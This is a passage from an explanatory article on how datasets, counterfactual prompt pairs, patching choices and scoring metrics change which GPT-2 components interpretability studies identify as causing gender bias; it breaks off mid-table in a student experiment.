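# How the choice of dataset and prompt pairs changes which model components are found to cause a social bias

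## What does it mean to say that a component causes a bias?

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they reproduce many of the social stereotypes in it. GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "she" a much higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that", but gives "he" the higher probability after "The doctor said that". Anyone with access to the probabilities can measure such a bias without looking inside the model. Since about 2020, some researchers have also searched for the parts of the model whose activity makes "she" more likely. They want to understand the model, and they hope to repair a few parts without disturbing the rest. This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour.

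The search for components that cause a bias uses pairs of contrasting prompts, and different pairs can lead to different components. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) warned of this sensitivity in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, after searching GPT-2 with three procedures. "Cause" has a quite narrow meaning in this research, and whether the sensitivity is a flaw of the method or a fact about the model depends largely on that meaning.

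### The parts of a language model

A GPT-style model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. For each token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these numbers and updates them by adding its output.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers do the reading and adding. An attention head moves information from earlier words to later ones. The model predicts the word after "The nurse said that" from the position of "that", which has no gender of its own, so some head has to carry whatever "nurse" implies about gender to that position. An MLP layer works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers also study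 smaller components called neurons, each of which is a single number that a layer computes.

All components write to the same stream, so a head in layer 9 can directly read what a head in layer 2 wrote. A connection from one component's output to another component's input is called an edge. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

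### The nurse and the man

The usual definition of a causal role comes from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which took it from medical statistics. In the paper's example, a drug treats a disease but also gives patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through aspirin, the mediator. For a language model, a change to the prompt corresponds to the drug, a measure of bias to the patient's health, and a component such as an attention head to the aspirin.

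The measure of bias for a prompt u is a ratio of two probabilities:

y(u) = p(anti-stereotypical pronoun | u) / p(stereotypical pronoun | u)

For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio y is 3.1/22.4, or about 0.14. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that the model leans towards the stereotype.

Vig and colleagues then replace the profession with a word that has a gender by definition, and they choose the gender that runs against the stereotype: "nurse" becomes "man", "doctor" becomes "woman". The altered sentence is the counterfactual prompt, and the two sentences together form a prompt pair. For "The man said that" the model gives "he" 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, so y rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change between the two:

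total effect = y(counterfactual prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

which here comes to 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. (The figure uses the rounded ratios; the unrounded ones give nearly 94.) Averaged over a whole dataset of such sentences, the total effect in GPT-2 small is about 112, against 0.12 in a copy of the model with random weights, so training is what puts the effect there. The average hides a wide spread, from 129 for stereotypically female professions down to 15 for stereotypically male ones.

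The total effect measures how far the prediction moves between two particular sentences, which can differ from the amount of bias in the model. Suppose a model had no stereotype about nurses, so that y = 1 for the first sentence, and completed "The man said that" exactly as GPT-2 does. Its total effect would still be 13.1/1 − 1 = 12.1, because "man" is a good reason to expect "he".

The other two effects divide this movement between the component under study and everything else:

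direct effect = y(counterfactual prompt, component held at its original value) / y(original prompt) − 1

indirect effect = y(original prompt, component set to its counterfactual value) / y(original prompt) − 1

Researchers average each effect over all prompt pairs in the dataset. They use the indirect effect to find the components that cause a bias. It measures what happens when the model reads "nurse" but one of its components behaves as though the word were "man", which never happens in normal use. Medical researchers have to estimate such quantities from different patients, because they can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Researchers studying a model can run the same sentence under any condition.

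Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with three measures other than the ratio, including the difference between normalised probabilities, and got broadly the same results.

### Patching one attention head

Chintam and colleagues applied this procedure to the outputs of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. The following example uses a single head and the nurse/man pair.

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probabilities of "he" and "she". This gives y = 0.14.
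2. Run it on "The man said that" and store what the head writes at the last position, the one from which the model predicts the next word.
3. Run "The nurse said that" again. When the computation reaches the head, throw away its output and insert the stored one. All later layers go on computing with the altered value.
4. Read off the new probabilities, compute y again, divide by 0.14 and subtract 1.

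As an invented example, if the swap changed the probability of "he" to 4% and "she" to 20%, the new y would be 0.20 and the head's indirect effect on this pair would be about 0.43, compared with a total effect of 92.6. Averaging the indirect effect over all prompt pairs gives the head's score, and scoring all 144 heads this way gives a ranking.

This is activation patching, and it leaves researchers to choose the prompts, which values to replace, and at which word. Chintam and colleagues replaced a head's output at the last word. Vig and colleagues, using the same kind of sentence, patched neurons at the position of the profession. To study heads, they used different sentences and replaced the attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly a head draws on each earlier word. One of their prompts reads "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" as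 the stereotypical continuation (she is the nurse) and "was screaming" as the anti-stereotypical one (she is the farmer). The counterfactual prompt changes "she" to "he". Both papers report indirect effects of attention heads on gender bias, but they measure those effects with different interventions.

An alternative to patching is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods of this kind, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer values from a counterfactual prompt because the model does produce such values, whereas zero may be a value the component never takes, and unusual values can make the model fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study.

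Saying that a head causes a bias therefore means roughly that, on a given set of prompt pairs, giving the head the value it has on the other prompt in the pair shifts the pronoun probabilities by a certain amount, as measured by a given score. This still establishes more than probing, an older method in which researchers train a small classifier to predict gender from a component's activity. If the classifier succeeds, the component contains information about gender, but the model may not use it.

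### From a ranking to a set of components

To get from a ranking to a localisation, researchers must decide which components to keep. The simplest rule, top-k, keeps the k components with the largest individual effects. It works well if components act independently, which depends on the type of component. For attention heads on their pronoun sentences, Vig and colleagues found that the separate indirect effects add up to nearly the effect of patching all heads at once (the gap was between 0.7% and 11.3% across models). For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects sum to 4.0, while patching all neurons together yields 112.3. Almost all of the effect therefore comes from neurons acting in combination, and a list of the individually strongest ones does little to explain how it arises.

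Greedy selection partly accounts for how components combine. It picks the strongest component, keeps it patched, measures all the others again, adds whichever now contributes most, and repeats until the set has k members. With this method, Vig and colleagues needed only 10 of the 144 heads to match the effect of patching them all. Greedy selection requires a new round of measurements for every head added, but checking every possible set is infeasible because 144 heads form more than 700 trillion sets of ten.

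Chintam and colleagues therefore tried a third approach, a learned mask. Each head receives a value between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its output comes from the counterfactual run. An optimiser adjusts these values together to change the pronoun prediction as much as possible while keeping the number of selected heads small and the model's other predictions close to the originals. The heads that end with high values form the localisation.

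Part of any list of "bias heads" reflects the rule used to select them, even when the prompts stay the same. On identical data, the top ten heads by individual effect, the top ten by learned mask and the heads from a circuit search (described below) had five heads in common. The mask also picked four heads that neither of the other methods found, perhaps because only the mask is learned with a penalty for disturbing the rest of the output. A comparison between datasets is therefore hard to interpret unless the selection rule stays the same.

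### Edges and circuits

A list of attention heads doesn't show how they work together. Edge methods instead look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough to produce the behaviour.

Automated circuit discovery (ACDC), Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, starts with the complete network and works backwards from the output. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one, replaces the value each edge carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt, and checks how much the model's predictions change. The standard measure of this change is the KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the divergence grows by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge. On a test in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000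 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Conmy and colleagues also describe a case close to gender bias, which Mathwin and colleagues had studied with ACDC. The model had to choose the pronoun that matches a name, so the task involved no stereotype. The prompts were sentences such as "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", which the model should finish with "he", and the counterfactuals replaced the name with "That person". In the resulting circuit, early components pick up the name, two heads in the middle of the network pass its gender to the word "is", and two late heads move it from there to the end of the sentence.

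ACDC has weaknesses that matter when comparing circuits. In one experiment in the paper that introduced it, the result depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. In a toy model from the same paper, either of two heads was sufficient for the output. ACDC discarded the first head it tested, because the second could do the job alone, and so reported a circuit with half the mechanism missing. The result also depends on the replacement values. On a task of completing Python documentation, zeros produced a larger circuit than counterfactual values did, and that circuit reproduced the model much less accurately. But on two tiny networks built to run a known program, it was zeros that recovered the correct circuit perfectly.

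Testing every edge separately is also slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the test with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching, uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes when the value on an edge changes slightly:

estimated effect = (value on counterfactual prompt − value on original prompt) × gradient on original prompt

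An edge carries many numbers, so the products are summed. Scoring all edges at once takes only one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The circuit consists of the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly between the two prompts, which it often does not. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated with true patching effects on the documentation task, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the true effects. Even so, the method recovered circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. This is encouraging for its practical use, although Syed and colleagues note that the hand-made circuits are an imperfect standard. A refinement by Hanna and colleagues, reviewed in *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), aims to find more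 faithful circuits by taking gradients at several points between the two runs instead of only at one end.

Faithfulness is the usual test of a finished circuit. Researchers leave the circuit alone, patch or ablate everything outside it, and see how much of the original behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)) / (m(full model) − m(empty circuit))

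where m is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two competing answers, and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible, because a circuit may leave out components that work against the behaviour. For bias this is more than a technicality: Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, and a researcher has to decide whether a head that holds a stereotype back belongs in the "bias circuit". Mueller and colleagues use two scores for this reason, one that rewards only components which promote the behaviour and one that rewards finding every component with a strong influence in either direction.

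Researchers now commonly use their benchmark to compare localisation methods. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) claims first place on its leaderboard with a method that learns its importance scores, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results from combining several methods. The benchmark's four tasks cover identifying a person in a sentence, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. None of them concerns a social bias, so a high rank is only indirect evidence that a method will find the right components for a stereotype.

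### Four recurring datasets

The nurse/man example comes from the **Professions** dataset. Vig and colleagues filled 17 templates, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] cried because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. Chintam and colleagues used 299 professions and 5,083 prompts.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced **WinoBias**, a dataset of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation, drawn from a list of 40 occupations, and contains a pronoun that refers to one of them. Working out who the pronoun refers to requires world knowledge in Type 1 sentences, whereas grammar is enough in Type 2 sentences. Vig and colleagues used only Type 1.

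**Winogender**, introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018), has 720 sentences built from 120 templates. Each sentence pairs one of 60 occupations with a second person, such as "the passenger" or "someone", and uses "she", "he" or "they" as the pronoun. *WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) later reported errors in the dataset and introduced a corrected version.

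*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of sentences, written by paid crowdworkers, on nine types of bias, including gender, race, religion, nationality and age. Only the words that identify the group differ within a pair, as in "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" instead of "trailer parks". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyping sentence, so 50% is ideal. Nangia and colleagues designed it for masked models, which fill in gaps using the words on both sides, but *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that it also works with models that predict the next word. The pairs have no fixed place where the model must choose between "he" and "she", so anyone who wants to patch components on CrowS-Pairs first has to replace the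 pronoun ratio with some comparison of whole sentences.

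## Why does the choice of prompt pair change which components are found?

The indirect effect is an average over the prompt pairs in the dataset, so it depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Each pair determines the value that researchers insert into a component. If a component has the same value on "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", the swap does not change the pronoun ratio y. The component's indirect effect for that pair is then zero, even if the component contributes a lot to the prediction.

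Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with Merkel as opposed to Biden. It misses components that recognise a political leader, or that prepare the model to name a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in", researchers can insert activations from "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, or from an Italian version of the sentence to find where it stores the language. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, a 2026 paper on multiple-choice questions, says that the counterfactual prompt "essentially defines the task".

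### A model with two heads

A small model, constructed for illustration, shows how far this can go. Its score is logit(he) − logit(she), where a logit is the raw number the model gives a token before converting all such numbers into probabilities. A positive score favours "he". Two attention heads add to the score:

- Head G reads definitional gender. It adds +3 for "man", −3 for "woman" and 0 for any occupation.
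- Head S reads occupational stereotype. It adds +1 for "doctor", −1 for "nurse", and 0 for "man", "woman" and "broadcaster".

On the prompt "The nurse said that", G adds 0 to the score and S adds −1, so the total is −1 and the model favors "she". Patching a head changes the score by the head's value on the counterfactual prompt minus its value on the "nurse" prompt.

| Counterfactual for "nurse" | Effect of G | Effect of S | Top head |
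|---|---|---|---|
| man | 3 − 0 = 3 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | G |
| doctor | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | S |
| broadcaster | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − (−1) = 1 | S |

Every row uses the same model, original sentence and score, but a researcher who keeps only the strongest head will report G or S depending on the counterfactual. None of the rows contains an error. Patching with "man" correctly identifies the heads that distinguish "nurse" from "man", and most of that difference comes from "man" being a male word. But G plays no part in the model's preference for "she" after "nurse", since the score would still be −1 without it.

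The size of an effect depends just as much on the pair. Head S has an effect of 2 when the comparison word is "doctor", which has the opposite stereotype, and 1 when it is "broadcaster", which has none (some bias studies use neutral or nonsense words here). A researcher who keeps every head with an effect above 1.5 would include S when using "doctor" and drop it when using "broadcaster".

### Heads that behave the same on both prompts

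Another head might push the score by +0.5 towards "he" whatever the subject of the sentence is. Patching misses this head because its effect is zero for all three counterfactuals. Zero-ablation finds it because setting its output to zero lowers the score by 0.5. Whether the head belongs in a list of bias components depends on what the researcher wants to know. A model that prefers "he" for everybody is biased, but comparing nurses with men or doctors can't detect that kind of bias. Zero-ablation can also miss heads. If a head raises "he" and "she" equally, removing it doesn't change the logit difference.

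Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe a network with the same property, a tiny transformer that runs a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One edge gives an attention head the position of each character. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another input changes nothing, and the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing the value with zeros removes the position information and breaks the program.

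This explains why zeros did better for Conmy and colleagues on their two tiny networks. They had defined the correct edges as those the network needs under zero-ablation, but then searched for them with values from other inputs. Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct edges as those that matter under patching, and adapted two of the three search algorithms to work on edges, as ACDC already did. All three then recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts alone doesn't define a best circuit, and that researchers also have to say what they replace a component's value with.

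### What an average hides

Suppose a dataset consists of two types of prompt in equal numbers, such as stereotypically female and stereotypically male professions, and that three heads have these effects:

| Head | Effect on type 1 | Effect on type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

C ranks first overall, though it ranks first on neither type. A ranks first if more than 60% of the prompts are of type 1, and B ranks first if fewer than 40% are. Two datasets made of the same sentences in different proportions can therefore produce different top heads. Researchers who pool several datasets must also decide how much weight to give each one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages over the prompts within each dataset and then over the datasets, which gives a small dataset as much weight as a large one.

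Real models show mixtures of this kind. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports GPT-2 circuits that were each found from a single prompt pair, on a simple sentence-completion task. Two of these circuits, with 712 and 754 edges, had a Jaccard index of only 0.126. Circuits were scored by the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. On one prompt, the other prompt's circuit worked fairly well, scoring 0.26 against 0.34 for the prompt's own circuit. In the reverse test, the full model scored 0.12 but the other prompt's circuit scored −0.22, which means it gave the wrong answer the higher probability. A single example doesn't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a component can help on one prompt and do harm on another, and an average over both would make it look unimportant.

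Miller and colleagues found a similar spread in a widely studied circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The circuit that Wang and colleagues worked out by hand reproduced, on average, 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. But faithfulness varied widely between prompts, with an interquartile range of up to 50% and a few extreme outliers, and it was systematically higher for one order of the names than for the other. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher values than averaging the logit differences first.

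Researchers disagree somewhat about how varied the prompts should be. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends diverse data and warns against relying on templates. It argues that components with different functions can look alike on narrow data. For example, a neuron that detects geographical terms and one that detects political terms may both seem only to promote the names of countries. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow variations to find components and a wide range of prompts to confirm a circuit. The example of A, B and C suggests that diversity helps only if researchers also report the effects for each type of prompt, because an average over more varied prompts can hide more differences between them.

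### The same sentence with a different name replaced

Studies that use different datasets rarely differ in their prompts alone. Miller and colleagues list six other choices, including the type of component, the replacement value, the word at which to patch and the direction of patching. They compared seven well-known studies, including the one by Vig and colleagues, and no two made all the same choices. More recent work, such as *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), treats the patching setting as something to evaluate together with the circuit.

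An experiment can isolate the effect of the counterfactual only by holding everything else fixed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, came close to this with the sentences about John and Mary. They ran GPT-2 small on 500 prompts, patched one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They inserted values from the original prompt into the counterfactual run, the reverse of what Vig and colleagues did. Their reference was Wang and colleagues' circuit, which includes three "name mover" heads that copy a name to the end of the sentence and four "S-inhibition" heads that largely determine which name is copied.

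In one version of the experiment, Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" in the counterfactual, so that the right answer became "John". With logit difference as the metric, patching detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. In the other version, they kept the second "John" and replaced the first two names with random ones. Patching then detected all three name movers but none of the S-inhibition heads. In both versions, it also detected two heads that work against the right answer.

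These results are the closest real counterpart to the two-headed model. Zhang and Nanda's explanation is that swapping the second name traces which of the two names is the answer, whereas using new names in the first clause traces where the model processes the names themselves. Either list of components alone would have given a misleading picture of the circuit, and the two together still missed parts of it. Zhang and Nanda recommend trying several counterfactuals wherever the task allows it.

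### Noise in place of a word

Some researchers add random noise to a word's embedding, the list of numbers that initially represents the word in the model, instead of replacing the word. This way they don't have to find a suitable second word, but they give up control over what changes. Noise on "nurse" would simultaneously blur gender, occupation and the fact that the word refers to a person.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with word replacement on several tasks. One was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, with 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". When they patched the MLP layers in groups of five, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as evidence that the model recalls facts there. The peak was far less visible with word replacement. Across different group sizes, the peak was two to five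 times higher with noise.

On the task of completing the dates of a war, which Conmy and colleagues also used, word replacement detected five attention heads and noise detected eight, measured by logit difference. The two methods had only three heads in common. Four of the five heads from word replacement also appear in circuits that others had found with more elaborate methods, while the results with noise were hard to interpret.

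The likely reason is that noise puts the model in a state it never reaches on real text. On the sentences about John and Mary, the name movers normally give an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After a word replacement they do the same with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads to their original values fully repaired the prediction after word replacement, but achieved only about half as much after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative. Noise also doesn't always exaggerate, since word replacement gave the sharper peaks for addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, by a factor of up to four. Zhang and Nanda still recommend word replacement whenever a suitable word exists.

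### Ratios, probabilities and logits

The two-headed model uses a difference of logits, while Vig and colleagues use a ratio of probabilities. The two are closely related. For a prompt whose anti-stereotypical pronoun is "he",

y = p(he) / p(she) = e^(logit(he) − logit(she))

so a patch that raises the logit difference by d has an effect of e^d − 1 on the ratio. For the pair nurse/man, head G's effect goes from 3 to 19.1 and head S's from 1 to 1.7. The order stays the same, but G now looks eleven times as important as S instead of three times.

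Over a whole dataset, the choice of score can also change the ranking of components. In the example with two types of prompt, an effect of 2 becomes 6.4 and an effect of 1.2 becomes 2.3. A and B then average 3.2 each, while C, which ranked first by logit difference, comes last with 2.3. This happens because an average of ratios gives great weight to the prompts with the largest effects. Vig and colleagues got broadly the same results with their other measures, so such reversals may not be common, but a difference between two papers' rankings may still come from the score.

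The ratio also gives scores of larger magnitude to heads that raise the logit difference than to heads that lower it by the same amount. A head that raises it by 2 scores 6.4, one that lowers it by 2 scores −0.86, and no head can score below −1. Components that work against the measured shift therefore look weaker than they are. Zhang and Nanda observed a similar problem with plain probabilities. In the counterfactual run, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head that works against the answer was detected only if patching it lowered the probability by at least about 0.027. Patching one of the two known heads of this kind lowered it by 0.022, so that head was missed. When the counterfactual used three unrelated names, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detected, although both were still detected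 with the logit difference.

The score can also change where in the sentence the important computation seems to happen. In Zhang and Nanda's factual recall experiment with noise, the MLP effects at the last token of the subject were 1.74 times those at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but 0.77 times when they measured logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, partly because components add to logits directly. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patch that simply damages the model tends to make its predictions more uniform. This would move the difference between "he" and "she" towards zero, which on a prompt about a nurse would look like a reduction in bias. Checking the two pronouns separately helps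 distinguish damage from a real reduction in bias.

### Where to patch, and in which direction

Information about the subject starts at the subject's position and reaches the end of the sentence only after an attention head has moved it there. The layers researchers find therefore depend partly on which word they patch at. Zhang and Nanda patched heads at every position in a four-layer model that completes Python documentation by copying the name of an argument. Using logit difference as the metric, they detected heads only in the first layer at the argument's position, and only in the last two layers at the end of the prompt.

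The same applies to the studies of gender bias. When Vig and colleagues patched neurons at the profession word, the strongest effects appeared in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer, where patching is close to replacing the word itself. Chintam and colleagues patched only the last word, so a head that only writes information at the position of "nurse" for later heads to use would score zero in their experiment.

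When components interact, the direction of patching can change which ones are found. Vig and colleagues insert values from the counterfactual into the original run. In the two-headed model, patching in the other direction would only flip the signs, so inserting values from "nurse" into the run on "man" gives G a score of −3 and S a score of −1. But suppose a model predicts "she" whenever at least one of two heads marks the subject as female. In the run on "nurse", giving one head its value from "man" changes nothing, because the other head still marks the subject as female, so neither head scores. In the run on "man", giving either head its value from "nurse" produces "she", so both score. If both heads must mark the subject as female for the model to predict "she", both score in the run on "nurse" and neither scores in the run on "man". Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and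 AND gates. Patching into the original run tests whether a component is necessary for a behaviour, and patching into the counterfactual run tests whether it is sufficient.

*In-Context Fixation* (2026) measured an example of this difference while studying why the model Pythia-1B sometimes follows the labels in its examples instead of the meaning of the text. Four of the model's 128 heads carried most of the signal, but no single head was necessary. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running every search in both directions and combining the results, and Mueller gives similar advice.

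It is less clear how much a search in one direction misses in practice. Some models have backup heads, which take over when another head fails, but Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these made up for only about 70% of the loss, so the original component could still be detected. Mueller notes that nobody had yet shown that a large language model contains components that do the same job at the same time and completely hide each other's effects. In Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, the effects of attention heads were nearly additive, which suggests that direction matters little for them. The neurons acted mostly in combination, so a search in the other direction could produce quite a different list of neurons.

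## Do different datasets and wordings for the same bias point to different components?

The clearest evidence that prompts affect which components a search finds comes from tasks that don't involve social bias, such as Zhang and Nanda's experiments with John and Mary. The evidence for social bias is weaker. Ideally, researchers would search the same model for the same bias with the same method and change only the dataset or the wording, but most published comparisons change something else as well. Together, these comparisons suggest that the components found for gender bias are fairly stable across sentences of the same form but can change a lot when the form changes.

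### Middle layers or late layers

Chintam and colleagues found most of their gender-bias heads in the last four of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. Vig and colleagues had found the strongest heads of the same model in the middle. The first six heads that their greedy selection picked were all in layers 4 and 5. Chintam and colleagues noticed the conflict and thought it might come from the datasets, since they had searched with Professions and the earlier study had searched for heads with WinoBias and Winogender. They didn't run their own search on WinoBias, which they used only to measure bias after fine-tuning, so this explanation is a hypothesis. The two studies differ in much more than the dataset:

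| | Vig and colleagues (heads) | Chintam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" | "The nurse said that" |
| Word replaced | "she" by "he", at the end | "nurse" by "man", near the start |
| Values patched | attention weights | the head's output at the last word |
| Score | "was screaming" against "was caring" | "he" against "she" |
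| Strongest heads | middle layers | mostly the last four layers |

The choice of which values to patch would matter even if two studies used the same sentences. A head's output at the last word is the sum of the information it reads from each word, weighted by its attention to that word. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the subject in both "The nurse said that" and "The man said that", and copies the subject's gender to the end of the sentence. Its attention weights are the same on both prompts, so replacing them does nothing and the head scores zero. Replacing its output can still have a large effect, because the output carries a different gender on each prompt. Vig and colleagues patched weights, so they could only detect heads that attend to different words when the pronoun changes.

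The heads they found fit this description. In one WinoBias sentence, a head in layer 5 attends from the pronoun to the person who fits the stereotype (the nurse, if the pronoun is "she"). Another head in layer 5 attends to the words right after the mention of this person, and a head in layer 4 attends to the other person. Such heads are useful for working out who "she" refers to.

WinoBias prompts end in a pronoun, so the gender is already there and the model has to decide which person it belongs to. Professions prompts end in "that" or "because", and attention heads have to bring the gender from the profession to the end of the prompt. Chintam and colleagues suggest that this happens late because MLP layers must first add information about the profession at the profession's own position. If they are right, both localisations could be correct for their own sentences, and they would differ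 because the datasets set different tasks.

Patching head outputs on both datasets would help separate these explanations. If WinoBias still pointed to the middle layers, the sentences would probably explain the conflict. If it pointed to the late layers, the use of attention weights probably would.

### What happens when the method stays the same

Vig and colleagues compared datasets while keeping other conditions nearly fixed. They patched attention weights in GPT-2 small on several versions of WinoBias and Winogender, and they report that the heads with the largest indirect effects overlap significantly. Different researchers wrote the two datasets, using different occupations and sentences, so the overlap is evidence that a new dataset does not always produce a new list of heads.

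But the two datasets are similar. The sentences in both describe two people and continue with a pronoun, and the counterfactual swaps "she" and "he" at the end. The result therefore shows stability when the content of the sentences changes but their form and the type of prompt pair stay the same.

The samples were also small, and the main analysis filtered them further. Only 160 prompts from WinoBias's development set, 130 from its test set and 44 from Winogender fitted the required format. The main analysis excludes prompts with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of those with a positive effect. For GPT-2 small, this leaves 87 of the 160 development prompts and about 20 of the 44 Winogender prompts. The filter raises the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249 on WinoBias and from 0.020 to 0.103 on Winogender. The main analysis therefore identifies the heads that matter on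 prompts where the model already behaves as the stereotype predicts.

On Professions, Vig and colleagues patched neurons and found that about 4% of those in GPT-2 small were enough to match the effect of patching all of them. Of this 4%, 57% were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. They therefore found gender bias in the middle layers with one kind of dataset and in the earliest layers with another. We can't attribute this difference to the dataset, because the type of component and the patched word also changed.

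In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) also report gender information outside the attention heads, highly localised in MLP layers, in three open-weight models working with clinical text. This doesn't contradict Chintam and colleagues, whose ranking and learned mask covered only attention heads and so could not have selected an MLP layer.

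### The same professions with a neutral counterfactual

Vig and colleagues also tested a different counterfactual on the Professions sentences. They replaced each profession, such as "nurse", with "person" instead of "man" or "woman", and measured the probability of "they". In GPT-2 medium, the average total effect fell from 116.0 to 9.6. The neurons' effects were also spread much more evenly across the layers, whereas with "man" and "woman" they were strongly concentrated at the start of the network.

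This is probably the closest that the older work on gender comes to testing the prompt pair alone, but it changes both the replacement word and the pronoun. "They" is also ambiguous, because the model may be predicting a plural, as in "The accountant said that they [the people] need to pay taxes". Vig and colleagues conclude that the model hasn't learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. A simpler explanation is that the new pair measures something other than the stereotype. "Nurse" and "person" differ in occupation as well as in associated gender, and neither word is a strong cue for a singular "they".

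Even within Professions, the wording strongly affects the size of the measured effect. To check the 17 templates, Vig and colleagues replaced the profession with "woman" and "man". With "woman", "she" was 2.5 times as probable as "he" in the weakest template and 45.1 times as probable in the strongest. With "man", "he" was between 3.0 and 55.4 times as probable as "she". Since the subject was the same word in every template within each range, these differences come from the rest of the sentence.

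Both studies averaged over all 17 templates, so we can't tell from their rankings whether the strongest components are the same for each template. Six templates end in "that" and eleven in "because", so a simple test would be to run the search separately on each group, which would keep the professions, the counterfactuals and the method the same.

The five heads that all three of Chintam and colleagues' methods selected can't fill this gap. So much overlap is unlikely to be chance, and it makes an accident of one selection rule a less likely explanation. But all three methods used the same prompt pairs, in which the replacement was always "man" or "woman". If these pairs favour heads that read definitional gender, all three methods will select such heads. Chintam and colleagues similarly warn that components which contribute to one form of gender bias may not contribute to another.

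### Gender from a name and gender stated outright

Chintam and colleagues suspect that models represent implicit and explicit gender bias in different components, which could explain why their measures of bias disagreed after fine-tuning. They did not test this by localising each form separately.

In 2026, a master's student posted an informal experiment online that compares implicit and explicit gender cues, although it involves no occupational stereotype. In the implicit condition, GPT-2 small had to infer gender from a name, as in "Alice gave Bob the book because", which the student expected it to continue with "she". The explicit condition used neutral names and stated the gender, as in "Alex, who is female, gave Jordan the book because". Each condition had only 20 prompts.

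The student patched one attention head at a time, using the logit difference between the right and the wrong pronoun as the score. The top five heads for the two conditions had two in common, a Jaccard index of 0.25. The student then set groups of heads to zero and recorded how the logit difference changed:

| Heads set to zero | Change on name prompts | Change on stated-gender prompts |
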